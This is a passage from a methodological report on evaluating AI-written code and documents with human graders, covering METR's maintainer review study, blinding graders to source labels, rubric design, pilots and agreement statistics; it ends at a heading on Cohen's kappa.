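Every gap in the first column is about four standard errors or more above zero. Uncertainty about the maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for good patches (32 of 47) has little effect on this result. The overall gap would be about 16 points if the rate were 54%, the low end of its confidence interval, and about 29 points if it were 80%, the high end. The gap would disappear only if the rate were 39% or lower.

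That 39% is also roughly the share of test-passing AI patches that the maintainers accepted, compared with 68% of test-passing human patches. The comparison is unfair to the AI systems because the human developers could usually revise their patches in response to comments, whereas each model had one attempt. METR also thinks that better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems in the AI patches.

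The figures in the table could also exaggerate the gap because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every AI patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. However, these patches weren't a random sample, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%.

Other audits of the benchmark found more serious problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests call a function by a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flagged 117 of the benchmark's 500 tasks for overspecified tests, including 58% of those that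 human annotators expected to take more than an hour.

A patch that failed a flawed task was not necessarily mergeable. But if maintainers would have accepted 18% of all the AI patches that failed the tests, the average gap would shrink from 24 points to about 13. To eliminate the gap, they would have had to accept about 39% of the failing patches, the same share as they accepted of the passing ones. The direct comparison between human and AI patches avoids this problem because it excludes every patch that failed.

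It is less clear how far the result extends beyond these maintainers. METR's standard error of 2.7 accounts for uncertainty from the choice of patches, but not from the choice of maintainers or projects. If we treat the three projects as a random sample of all projects, the standard error of their average gap is 7.6, and the 95% interval runs from −4 to 61. An interval this wide is unsurprising with only three projects. The gap appears in all three, and the August study found the same pattern in two other projects with different reviewers, which is some evidence that the result generalizes.

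The size of the gap in any one project means much less. It was 43 points in pytest and 23 in Sphinx, but only one maintainer graded the patches in each project. Standards for patches may be higher in pytest, or its maintainer may have been unusually strict.

### The trend does not

METR also asked whether maintainers' acceptance of AI patches was rising more slowly than the patches' test pass rate. It estimated that acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points per year more slowly, a difference statistically significant only at the 10% level. The difference falls to 4.1 points when METR leaves out GPT-5, which was not state of the art on this benchmark, and it reverses for scikit-learn patches. METR calls the evidence weak.

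Without the division by 68%, the difference is 15.5 points per year, more than three standard errors from zero. We should expect a difference of about this size even if the chance that a test-passing patch is mergeable had not changed, so it doesn't show that code quality is falling behind. METR's figures imply that the tests' pass rate rose by about 28 points per year. If maintainers had accepted the same 39% of test-passing patches from every model, their acceptance rate would have risen by 0.39 × 28 = 11 points per year, 17 points less than the pass rate.

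METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. The confidence interval for the difference in doubling time between the two grading methods ran from −158 to 2 months, which METR says is too wide to take seriously.

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reanalysis on the blog Entropic Thoughts, reaches the stronger conclusion that merge rates have not improved since early 2025. It compares three descriptions of the data: a steady rise, a single step up in late 2024, and no change. To test each one, the author leaves out a data point, fits the description to the rest, and measures how badly it predicts the missing point. The average squared error was lowest for no change, the simplest description, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the steady rise.

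The reanalysis is right that these data don't establish a steady rise, but they don't establish a plateau either. There are only five models, and the squared errors correspond to typical misses of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, which are hardly different. The method also puts sloping lines at a disadvantage. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet is left out, a line fitted to four models released within about seven months of each other has to be extended eight months into the past, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction. The method even gives a lower error for no change than for the step that the author sees in the plot, and a test that misses such a step could easily miss gradual improvement too.

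More recently, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which grades patches by criteria that maintainers wrote. Its tasks and scoring are too different from METR's to add these figures to METR's trend line. To measure the trend, the same maintainers, or at least maintainers whose strictness is known, would have to review newer models' patches alongside some of the old ones.

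### The reviews that would have settled it

A modest overlap sample would have shown whether the maintainers' rejections were noise. METR would have needed a second maintainer for Sphinx and another for pytest, since scikit-learn already had two. The pairs would then have worked as follows:

- **Human patches:** both maintainers of a project review all of its human patches, 47 across the three projects. If the true agreement is 56%, the 95% confidence interval will run from about 42% to 70%. If they agree on 45 of the 47, it will run from 86% to 99%. This is easily enough to tell the two explanations apart, though not to measure a mixture precisely.
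- **AI patches:** both also review 50 AI patches that passed the tests, ten from each model, chosen at random. Maintainers may agree more or less about AI patches than about human ones, and chance-corrected agreement needs a mixture of good and bad work.
- **Independence:** neither maintainer sees the other's verdict or discusses a patch until both have finished, and both write down their main reason for each rejection.
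- **Past standards:** for every rejected patch, both also answer whether the project would have merged it when the issue was new.

This adds 97 reviews to the original 343, or 28% more work.

The question about past standards matters because two maintainers can reject the same patch even if standards haven't changed. For example, both may have been wary of approving code without the project's automated checks. That caution would count against good AI patches too, so dividing by the acceptance rate for human patches would still be reasonable. If both instead answer that the project would have merged the patch then but wouldn't now, the patch should no longer count as known-good, and METR should remove it from the baseline before dividing.

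## Hiding the source and preparing the items

Items usually reach a grader with other information attached. A patch comes with its author's name, a report comes with the date and the name of the software that saved it, and either may come with a test result or a colleague's opinion. Most of the work of blinding is finding and removing this information before grading starts.

### What a grader could find out

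| Information | Where it slips through | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Names, photos, job titles, email addresses | Trust in the author carries over to the work |
| Model | Lines that coding tools add automatically, file names, stock phrases | Graders favour or punish a particular model |
| Experimental condition | Folder names, item numbers | Graders expect the "improved" version to be better |
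| Automated score | Test results, a judge model's verdict | Graders drift towards it, so their scores can no longer check it |
| Other graders' scores | Shared spreadsheets, comments, conversation | Agreement looks higher than it is |

If graders need some of this information, they should at least get the same information about every item. METR told its maintainers that the patches had passed the tests, which may have made them more lenient but couldn't favour one model over another.

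Blinding removes the bias that comes from knowing the source, but it doesn't reduce random disagreement between graders. Suppose graders take half a point off any report they know an AI system wrote, and each grader's scores also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point. Hiding the source removes the half-point penalty, but the standard deviation is still 1 point, so two graders' scores for the same report will still typically differ by √2, or about 1.4 points.

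### How much labels sway graders

The cleanest evidence that source labels affect judgments comes from experiments that put different labels on identical work. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people which passage in a pair better matched the intended style. The AI version was chosen 55.3% of the time by people who saw no labels, 47.8% by those who saw correct labels and 61.5% by those who saw swapped labels. Swapping the labels therefore moved the result by 13.7 percentage points, and a study with correct labels would have missed the slight preference for the AI versions. The same swap moved the choices of thirteen AI models by 34.3 points, which is a good reason to remove labels from a judge model's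 prompt too.

In code review, AI labels seem to matter less, at least among programmers who use AI themselves. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. They randomly varied whether the description said that AI had helped and whether the author had a junior or senior title. The AI label had no detectable effect. The 95% confidence interval for its standardised effect on the author's perceived competence ran from −0.13 to +0.06, which rules out a penalty as large as the 0.28 that Gai and colleagues found at a Chinese technology company in 2025. That penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI, whereas 97.8% of the Microsoft engineers used it to write code.

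*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) also found no statistically supported effect of labelling code revisions as human or AI on whether 385 participants accepted them. Participants did accept more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, which blinding can't fix.

The job titles in the Microsoft experiment did affect ratings. Engineers rated the same code 0.15 lower, and its author's competence 0.18 lower, when the author was described as junior. A study that removes the AI label but keeps names and titles may leave the more important information visible.

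A label may also fail to change the scores because graders don't notice it. Butler and colleagues didn't check this directly. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 300 readers a very short story, with or without an author line above it, and 43 of them couldn't correctly say afterwards what they had been told about the author. Among the 254 readers who passed the checks, the label made no reliable difference to the ratings, but it did change their estimates of the work involved, which were 148 minutes when the story was labelled "human" and 6 minutes when the same story was labelled "AI". A rubric that rewards effort would probably turn that into a difference in scores.

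Labels can change how people review even if the verdict stays the same. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as generated by a language model. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer when it was more complex, but scanned it no more thoroughly.

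Reviewers themselves report much larger differences. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further results from the survey of 239 practitioners behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by the same four researchers. Of the respondents, 64.9% said they initially trust AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving them. If part of a change remained uncertain, 43.9% would block an AI-authored pull request until someone resolved the uncertainty, compared with 19.4% for a human one.

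These are stated attitudes, and the survey always put the question about human pull requests first, with the AI question on the same page, which encourages respondents to contrast the two. The two kinds of pull request may also really differ in size, quality and whether anyone can answer questions about them. The experiments varied only the label, so they are better evidence of how a label affects grades. They suggest that the effect ranges from roughly nothing to more than ten percentage points, depending on the graders and the work. Researchers can't know in advance where their own graders fall in that range, and deleting a label takes almost no effort.

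### Preparing the items

Someone who will not be grading should prepare the items. That person gives each item a random number and keeps the list linking numbers to sources where graders can't open it. They must also remove names, photos, titles, email addresses, dates and file properties. AI output needs a closer check because Claude Code and some other coding agents add a co-author line to their changes by default, and chat models often introduce their work with phrases such as "Here is the rewritten version". If the project is public, graders should also agree not to search for the patch that originally solved the problem.

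All items then get the same format, with one document template for reports and one review page for patches, so graders cannot recognise a system by its layout. Items made by humans must go through the same cleaning, or a tidy appearance will become a sign of AI.

Each grader should receive the items in a different random order. If everyone grades system A in the morning and system B late in the afternoon, the effect of tiredness on the grades will look like a difference in quality. When graders choose between two items shown side by side, the left and right positions should also be random. Suppose graders who see two equally good essays choose the left one 55% of the time. A system that always appears on the left will then win 55% of its comparisons with an equally good rival, instead of the 50% it would win with random positions.

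Several versions of the same task should not appear close together, because graders will judge the second against the first instead of against the standard. (Preference judgments are the obvious exception.) Spreading the versions over separate waves of grading avoids this. With two models, a human version and 30 tasks divided randomly into three groups, the plan could look like this:

| Tasks | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
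|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Model A | Model B | Human |
| 11–20 | Model B | Human | Model A |
| 21–30 | Human | Model A | Model B |

Every wave contains 30 items in random order, ten from each source, and no task appears twice in a wave. If graders become stricter between waves, or learn from the first solution to a task what a good one looks like, this affects all three sources equally.

Finally, the set needs some items whose purpose is to test the graders:

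- Human-made items give the blinding something to hide. If all the work comes from AI systems, a grader who knows what the study is about also knows the source.
- Known-good items show how often graders reject acceptable work, as METR's 47 human patches did. A few plausible items with known serious faults show the opposite error.
- Duplicates show how consistent each grader is. They belong in different waves, and there should be several of them, since six of the 28 graders at King's College London noticed the one program that the researchers had repeated.

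### Locking the scores

Graders should submit their scores before they learn the source, the automated score or anyone else's opinion. The grading software should then lock those scores. A grader who has second thoughts can enter a second score, which is recorded next to the first. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) deliberately collected two sets of scores by asking readers the same questions about a text before and after telling them that AI had written it.

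*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) shows how to reveal information in stages and how differently people answer after seeing it. The benchmark contains 615 questions from 238 business school teaching cases, such as whether a hospital should promote a brilliant doctor who works badly with others. For each question, an automated process turned the instructor's solution into a checklist of criteria. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marked which criteria an AI system's answer met, and the score was the percentage met.

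To check these scores, three graders with experience of business school grading went through seven steps for each answer:

1. Decide whether the question and the instructor's solution were usable.
2. Write their own checklist.
3. Read the AI system's answer for the first time and score it against that checklist.
4. See the automated checklist and rate it acceptable, mainly acceptable or unacceptable.
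5. See the judge model's score and reasoning, and rate them on the same scale.
6. Compare the two checklists.
7. Compare the two scores and say whether they preferred the automated one, preferred their own or considered them equivalent.

Graders were blind to everything automated during the first three steps. They also wrote their checklists before reading the answer, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to it. The drawback is that two graders could disagree because they wanted different things from an answer or because they read it differently, and the scores don't show which. Checklists averaged 10.7 criteria, and two graders' checklists differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria.

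The published results cover ten answers, each scored by all three graders, for a total of 30 human scores. The Spearman correlation between these and the judge model's scores was 0.54, where 1 means both sets of scores rank the answers in the same order and about 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The judge model's scores were 6.4 percentage points higher on average. They were within ten points of the human score in 12 of 30 pairs (40%), while two graders' scores were within ten points of each other in 14 of 30 (46.7%).

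The judge model agreed with the graders almost as often as they agreed with each other, but the graders didn't agree very often. For one answer, the human scores ranged from 0% to 100%. The correlation is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.22 to 0.75 if the 30 pairs were independent, but they come from only ten answers. Treating them as ten observations gives an interval of −0.14 to 0.87.

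The figures from after the unblinding look far better. Graders rated the automated checklist acceptable or mainly acceptable every time, and the judge model's score 96% of the time. In 74% of comparisons they preferred the automated score or considered the two equivalent. (The last two percentages don't fit 30 judgments but do fit 27, so a few are probably missing.)

This approval can't be counted alongside the correlation as independent evidence that the automated scores are right, because the graders gave it just after reading the judge model's checklist, score and reasoning, any of which could have persuaded them. In 60% of cases their own blind score had differed from the automated one by more than ten points, yet they rejected only one automated score. They may have been persuaded, or "mainly acceptable" may be an easy standard to meet. Some of the persuasion may have been justified,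 since a grader who learns that their own checklist missed an important point should change their mind. The approval still shows that experienced graders rarely found the scores indefensible.

A small addition to the protocol would test whether the graders' approval is evidence that the automated scores are accurate. For a random half of the answers, the graders would see a false automated score, 25 points too high or too low, with reasoning that supports it. Their approval would be informative if they accepted 95% of the real scores and 40% of the false ones, but it would be almost no evidence of accuracy if they accepted 90% of the false ones too.

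### When the style gives the source away

Graders may recognise AI work without a label, from a comment on every line of code or a summary at the end of every section. In OpenAI's GDPval, which compares AI output with professionals' work, stylistic cues of this kind could reveal the source. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers couldn't reliably identify machine-generated code unaided. A reviewer who has read fifty patches from one model may still have learned to recognise its style, so each study needs to test whether its own graders can identify the source.

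The test is to ask graders to guess the source of each item and compare their guesses with chance. They should do this only after locking all their scores, since the question will make them look for clues. Suppose a reviewer has graded 40 AI patches and 20 human ones, and guesses as follows:

| | Guessed AI | Guessed human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patches | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Human patches | 8 | 12 | 20 |

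The reviewer is right 44 times out of 60, or 73%. Because 40 of the 60 patches came from AI, answering "AI" every time would be right 67% of the time, so 50% is too low a baseline. (In METR's study, with 296 AI patches and 47 human ones, that figure would be 86%.) The fair comparison is with someone who also says "AI" 40 times but picks the patches at random. That person would be right about 40 × 40/60 + 20 × 20/60 = 33 times and would reach 44 only about 0.3% of the time, so the blinding is not fully hiding the source.

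The reviewer said "AI" for 80% of the AI patches and 40% of the human ones. We would expect this gap of 40 percentage points if the reviewer had recognised 40% of the patches and guessed the rest. How much this matters depends on how strongly labels affect the grades. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, AI passages were chosen 7.5 percentage points less often with correct labels than with no labels. If recognising an item has the same effect as reading its label, recognising 40% of the items would lower the rate at which AI items are chosen by about 0.4 × 7.5 = 3 points.

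Lower grades for patches that the reviewer guessed were AI-written don't necessarily show bias. A reviewer who expects AI code to be bad will guess "AI" whenever the code is bad, so the low grade may have caused the guess. Similarly, when Butler and colleagues asked the engineers in the Microsoft experiment to report the author's job level, which was on the screen, only 48.1% of the answers were correct. Many engineers had apparently taken it as a question about how good the code was.

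Asking for the reason behind each guess helps to separate the two, since "it comments every line" is a clue about the source and "it doesn't work" is not. Written explanations of the grades can also reveal suspicions about the source. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected explanations in a blind comparison of human and AI prose, partly to catch readers who were choosing at random. In their engineers' optional feedback, Butler and colleagues found mentions of AI in 28 of 238 responses about code with the AI label and 7 of 236 about code without it.

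### The cost of heavier masking

If graders can identify the source, deleting comments, renaming variables or rewriting descriptions in a uniform style may help hide it, but each of these also changes the work being judged.

Comments are the clearest example. In the invoicing program, a comment explaining that the tax office matches invoices by exact name might convince a reviewer that a patch is right. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers AI-generated solutions with or without comments. The comments significantly affected how much of the code the programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise. Deleting comments also puts systems that write useful ones at a disadvantage and helps those that write misleading ones.

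The description of a pull request is also hard to remove, because it helps reviewers. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 70.3% of respondents said a clear statement of intent and constraints was among the things that most help them review a human pull request efficiently. Even running the project's automatic formatter on every patch can affect the grades, because it repairs formatting errors, one of the five kinds of failure that METR's staff counted in August 2025.

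A reasonable rule is to remove only what a maintainer would ignore when deciding whether to merge. This excludes a line naming the coding tool or a cheerful greeting at the top of the description, but keeps the comments, even if graders could recognise the source from them.

Known-good items can show whether a kind of masking makes reviewers reject good work. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 80 known-good patches, 40 with comments and 40 without, so that every patch is read once in each form. If they accept 56 of the 80 with comments and 40 of the 80 without, deleting the comments has lowered the acceptance rate from 70% to 50%, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. It would then be better to leave the comments in and report how often reviewers guessed the source, because a leak that shifts the result by about three points does much less damage than a twenty-point shift from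 masking.

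## Writing the rubric and training the graders

Blinded graders can still disagree because they are applying different criteria. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, tested this at Google on 52 AI-written patches for five bugs. All the patches passed the tests, and three of the researchers judged whether each patch was a valid fix. When each researcher used their own rubric, Fleiss' kappa, which measures chance-corrected agreement on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.31. When two of them used the same rubric, kappa was between 0.53 and 0.84.

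Each researcher also judged the patches twice, once with their own rubric and once with a colleague's. The two sets of verdicts agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.35 to 0.49. The verdicts varied more with the rubric than with the person using it.

### One overall judgement or separate criteria

An overall judgement lets graders weigh everything they notice, including problems that nobody anticipated. Separate criteria show why an item failed and help graders remember what to check. They work best when each one tests a single observable fact. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for software documentation, gives the example of a settings file that can now contain several documents. One criterion checks whether the documentation says that the program reads these documents in order, and another checks whether it says that later values take precedence. A criterion such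 as "Explains multi-document values well" would be too vague.

Splitting a judgement into criteria doesn't automatically raise agreement. When people scored students' written answers in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), only 5 of 31 criteria in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine reached even tentatively acceptable agreement. The graders often agreed more on the overall score. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), separate criteria slightly raised judge models' correlation with human scores on one essay task, but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.536 to 0.167 on another kind of task.

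Agreement seems to depend more on the kind of criteria in a rubric than on how many there are. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) compared instructors' scores on physics exams with a model's and found higher agreement on well-defined skills, such as converting between two forms of a vector, than on criteria that required interpretation.

A rubric with separate criteria also needs a rule for combining their scores. With a simple average, a patch that wipes the customer database might score 95% because it passes 19 of 20 criteria. Liu and colleagues cap the score at 60 out of 100 if an item has any blocking defect. The coding benchmark in Lu, Pan and colleagues' *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026) gives such an item zero.

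### Verdicts, scales and anchors

The choice between a yes-or-no verdict and a scale can change a study's result even when the reviews are the same. In METR's study, maintainers gave both a verdict and a rating of how close each patch was to mergeable. If ratings above 80% count as passes, the uncorrected gap between the tests' and the maintainers' pass rates shrinks from 34.9 percentage points to 23.8. Shi and colleagues warn that a yes-or-no verdict may exaggerate how often patches fail, since acceptability is a matter of degree. Collecting both a verdict and a rating takes a reviewer only a few more seconds.

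Adding points to a scale helps only until the gaps between them are small compared with the grader's inconsistency. Suppose a grader's impressions of the same report vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Rounding each impression to an allowed score adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 times the gap between scores.

| Allowed scores between 1 and 5 | Gap between scores | Total scatter |
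|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Expanding a rating scale from three points to five is worthwhile, but adding more gains very little. Each point also needs an anchor, a written description of what earns that score, and it is hard to write nine that graders can tell apart. An even number of points has the advantage of giving undecided graders no middle score to choose.

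Anchors are clearer with examples. For the report on missed factory deadlines, a four-point scale for the evidence might look like this:

| Score | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evidence is missing or contradicts the main conclusion | Blames suppliers, although the parts for every late order arrived on time |
| 1 | Another obvious explanation fits equally well | Blames an old machine that late and punctual orders both went through |
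| 2 | The evidence supports the conclusion but has an important gap | Shows that late orders waited for one machine, using a single week's records |
| 3 | The evidence supports the conclusion and rules out obvious alternatives | Shows the same over a year, and that orders bypassing the machine were on time |

Some studies also make graders explain certain scores. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) requires a written justification for a 0 or a 3, but not for a 1 or a 2. This discourages careless extreme scores but makes the middle scores less work to give, so requiring a short reason for every score would be safer.

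Graders also need a rubric when they choose between two responses, because one may have better evidence and the other a clearer argument. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced graders each chose the better AI response in 100 pairs. They chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written rubrics but only 61% of the time with model-written ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Turning "Is this mergeable?" into a rubric

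Two reviewers who disagree about whether a patch is mergeable may agree about everything in it. One has in mind the project's strictest maintainer, and the other would merge anything that improves the code. For the invoicing program, the instructions could settle this as follows:

| What the question leaves open | Instruction to reviewers |
|---|---|
| Whose standard | Decide as a maintainer of this project would, whatever your own team would do |
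| Which date | Apply the project's rules as of 1 December 2026, even if the issue is older |
| Which tests | The patch passed the project's existing tests, and the results are attached. Nobody asked the author to write new ones, so ignore their absence |
| What blocks a merge | Reject the patch if it leaves the reported problem unsolved, breaks something else, can corrupt customer data, changes unrelated files, or duplicates existing code |
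| What does not | Note awkward names, unclear comments and formatting errors, but do not reject the patch for them |
| Missing information | If you can't tell whether a defect is present, mark it "unknown" |

The list of blocking defects is the hardest part to write. METR let each maintainer decide which defects were blocking, which suits a study of what real maintainers do but makes disagreements hard to explain. Liu and colleagues' list includes misstating what the product does, inventing a command and giving an unsafe instruction, and it excludes stylistic preferences and optional examples. *MathlibPR* (2026), which concerns patches to a library of formal mathematics, prompts a judge model to label each criterion as good, concern, blocker or unknown. These labels would work for human reviewers too.

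The rubric needs an explicit rule for changes that go beyond the task. In a larger set of 115 patches, Shi and colleagues' raters disagreed about 34. Nine of those disagreements were about whether to accept unnecessary changes, and another eight came from ambiguous rubrics.

Before anyone grades with the rubric, its author should look for solutions it would score wrongly. Lu and colleagues had each rubric author write a wrong solution that might still pass and a valid one that differed from the original fix. If the valid one fails, the rubric is too rigid. The rubric authors also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores would separate them. A rubric is especially likely to be too rigid when its author starts from the original fix. Shi and colleagues had a model draft 50 rubrics this way, and reviewers had to loosen ten that accepted only close copies of the original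 fix.

### The pilot round

Even a careful rubric will contain wording that its author finds clear and graders don't. A pilot round finds it before it affects the results:

1. All graders independently score the same 10 to 30 items.
2. They compare scores and discuss the disagreements. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, the two raters discussed any gap of two or more points on the 0–3 scale.
3. The rubric's author rewrites the wording that caused them.
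4. The graders independently score a fresh set, and the cycle repeats if they still disagree too often.

The pilot should include many borderline items, since graders learn little from items everyone agrees on. *Thomson* (2026) recommends this and sends any deadlock to a neutral expert, so that it isn't "settled by whoever argues longer". Some disagreement should remain, since the purpose, according to *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), is to establish consistent criteria without forcing agreement on truly ambiguous cases.

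The rubric itself should include whatever the graders agree on. The three raters in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) agreed on interpretations at a meeting but recorded them only in informal notes and left the rubric unchanged. A grader who joined later, or a judge model given the same rubric, would work to a different standard.

Pilot items should not count toward the reported agreement. Their first scores came from an older version of the rubric. If graders score them again, agreement is inflated because the graders remember what they decided in discussion and the rubric's author has fitted the new wording to those items. In *SciEval* (2026), two coders rated 29 science lessons with a kappa of 0.227. After training, they scored the same 29 again and reached 0.724, but the improvement could be largely due to memory. The 0.858 they reached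 on the full set of 221 lessons is more convincing, because most of those lessons were new to them.

Pooling pilot items that graders have discussed with fresh items can noticeably distort the agreement rate. If graders agree on 95% of 30 pilot items after discussing them and on 75% of 100 fresh items, the pooled rate is about 80%, but 75% is the better estimate of how often they will agree on new items.

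### Eight annotators and a kappa of 0.135

Agreement between graders differed widely in two studies from 2026. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models predict research ideas from earlier papers, and a judge model decided whether later papers had realised them. To check the judge, eight annotators, all authors or members of their research group, compared predicted ideas with published papers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They produced 400 labels for 340 pairs, but only 30 pairs had more than one annotator, and Fleiss' kappa on those was 0.135.

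With so few shared pairs, the 95% interval extends roughly 0.2 in either direction, but even its upper end is low. The task is hard, since an idea and a paper can share a problem and differ in method. The annotators also had only brief instructions, whereas the judge model had a 0–3 scale for each of three criteria, with an anchor for every point and four worked examples. The researchers acknowledge that this difference may explain some of the disagreement, so the study can't show how well people would agree if they had the judge's rubric.

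In an earlier version of the check, one expert labelled 80 pairs, then saw the judge's reasoning and reconsidered the pairs where the two disagreed. The expert ended up confirming 36 of the judge's 40 matches, or 90%, compared with 45.6% in the blind study.

### Three experts and 99.8% agreement

Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, studied professional tasks such as preparing a rooftop solar assessment from maps and building records. For each of 50 tasks, three experts in the field independently graded one AI-made deliverable without knowing which model had made it. They marked every criterion pass or fail and wrote down why. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time (Fleiss' kappa 0.996).

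Every criterion in the benchmark has a weight from 1 to 5, and the experts graded only the 52% with weights of 3 to 5. Before grading, the researchers also removed redundant checks that high-scoring deliverables had passed, to keep a balance of passes and failures. Removing these easy verdicts probably made agreement look slightly worse. The effect of leaving out the low-weight criteria is unknown, and Singh and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over exactly to minor formatting checks.

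They expected near-unanimity because their criteria are objective, specifying a computed value, a tolerance or a required field. The graders were in effect checking deliverables against an answer key that somebody had already written. Most of the judgement went into deciding what the key should contain, and the 99.8% agreement doesn't measure whether another expert would have written the same key. Patel and colleagues' graders, who each wrote their own checklist for a business case, often produced quite different ones.

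One way to test this is to have other experts independently write criteria for some of the tasks. Liu and colleagues had project maintainers do this for 21 documentation tasks, and the study's own rubrics covered 89% of the maintainers' criteria, weighted by importance.

### What narrow criteria leave out

Narrow criteria make scores more reliable but can make them less valid. For example, a solar assessment could pass every check on its figures and still bury the one finding that the city council needs. The correlation between a score and true quality equals the square root of the score's reliability times the correlation between quality and what the score actually measures. An overall judgement that measures exactly the right thing with a reliability of 0.4 would therefore correlate about 0.63 with quality, while a checklist with a reliability of 0.95 would correlate only about 0.49 if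 what it measures correlates 0.5 with quality.

| Method | Correlation with quality, one grader | Average of four graders |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Narrow checklist | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The judgement on which graders disagree more is the better measure here. Adding graders improves it much further if their errors are independent, but more graders can't supply what the checklist omits.

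Narrow criteria can capture subtle qualities if someone who knows the project writes them. In one FrontierCode task, a model had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest the old way. The output was identical, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line, so the maintainer had made this a blocking defect. But such criteria take a lot of work. Lu and colleagues report that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task.

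An easier safeguard is to ask reviewers for an overall verdict as well as a judgment on each criterion. If they reject 12 of the 60 patches that pass every criterion, their reasons will show what the rubric is missing.

### Choosing graders and keeping them consistent

A qualified grader knows the standard, can check whether the work satisfies it, and has no stake in the result. Few people meet all three conditions. The annotators in the forecasting study understood the research but belonged to the group that ran it. METR's maintainers knew their projects, but METR paid them a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality. The bonus encourages care but might also encourage finding fault.

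Graders need less expertise when the criteria are more explicit. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), someone without subject expertise applied rubrics based on the views of people who knew the artifacts. Agreement with another annotator was 0.92 for a traditional board game but 0.64 for a guide cane. Some disagreements came from ambiguous criteria, which an expert might have been able to interpret from experience.

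Many studies also test graders before letting them grade. In *SafeTutors* (2026), annotators studied a clearly safe, a clearly unsafe and a borderline example for each risk, then had to match at least 80% of the reference labels on a pilot of 15 or 30 items. A test this short often gives the wrong result. With 30 items, someone who would match 70% of labels in the long run passes about 16% of the time, and someone who would match 85% fails about 15% of the time.

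Graders may also pass only because they have learned the trainers' opinions. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), two annotators shared a stricter reading of the rules after training. They agreed with each other but still agreed little with the study's original labels, so someone had to decide which reading was right.

Graders can change over a long study. Tired reviewers may overlook defects, and reviewers who have seen fifty bad patches may become more lenient toward a mediocre one. Long checklists probably make these problems worse. Even with a shared rubric, Shi and colleagues' raters disagreed most often because someone had overlooked a requirement, which happened with 15 of the 34 disputed patches. Short sessions help, and recording the time spent on each item can show when a grader has begun to rush.

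The in-semester graders in *Exposía* (2026), a study of student research proposals, met every week to calibrate their grading. Such meetings should use items from outside the study, or the graders' scores will no longer be independent. The meetings keep graders consistent with each other, but the whole group can still become stricter over time. Re-grading early items at the end can detect this drift, but ten items are enough to detect only large shifts. If each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average change across ten items has a standard error of 0.22 points, so a drift of less than about 0.4 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

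## Agreement on accept or reject verdicts

A clear rubric and some training should bring reviewers' verdicts closer together. To find out how close, at least two reviewers have to judge the same patches independently. Suppose reviewers A and B each judge 100 patches:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| A rejects | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

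Raw agreement is the share of patches on which the two graders give the same verdict. They both accept 40 of the 100 patches and both reject 35, so raw agreement is (40 + 35) / 100 = 0.75.

### Cohen's kappa

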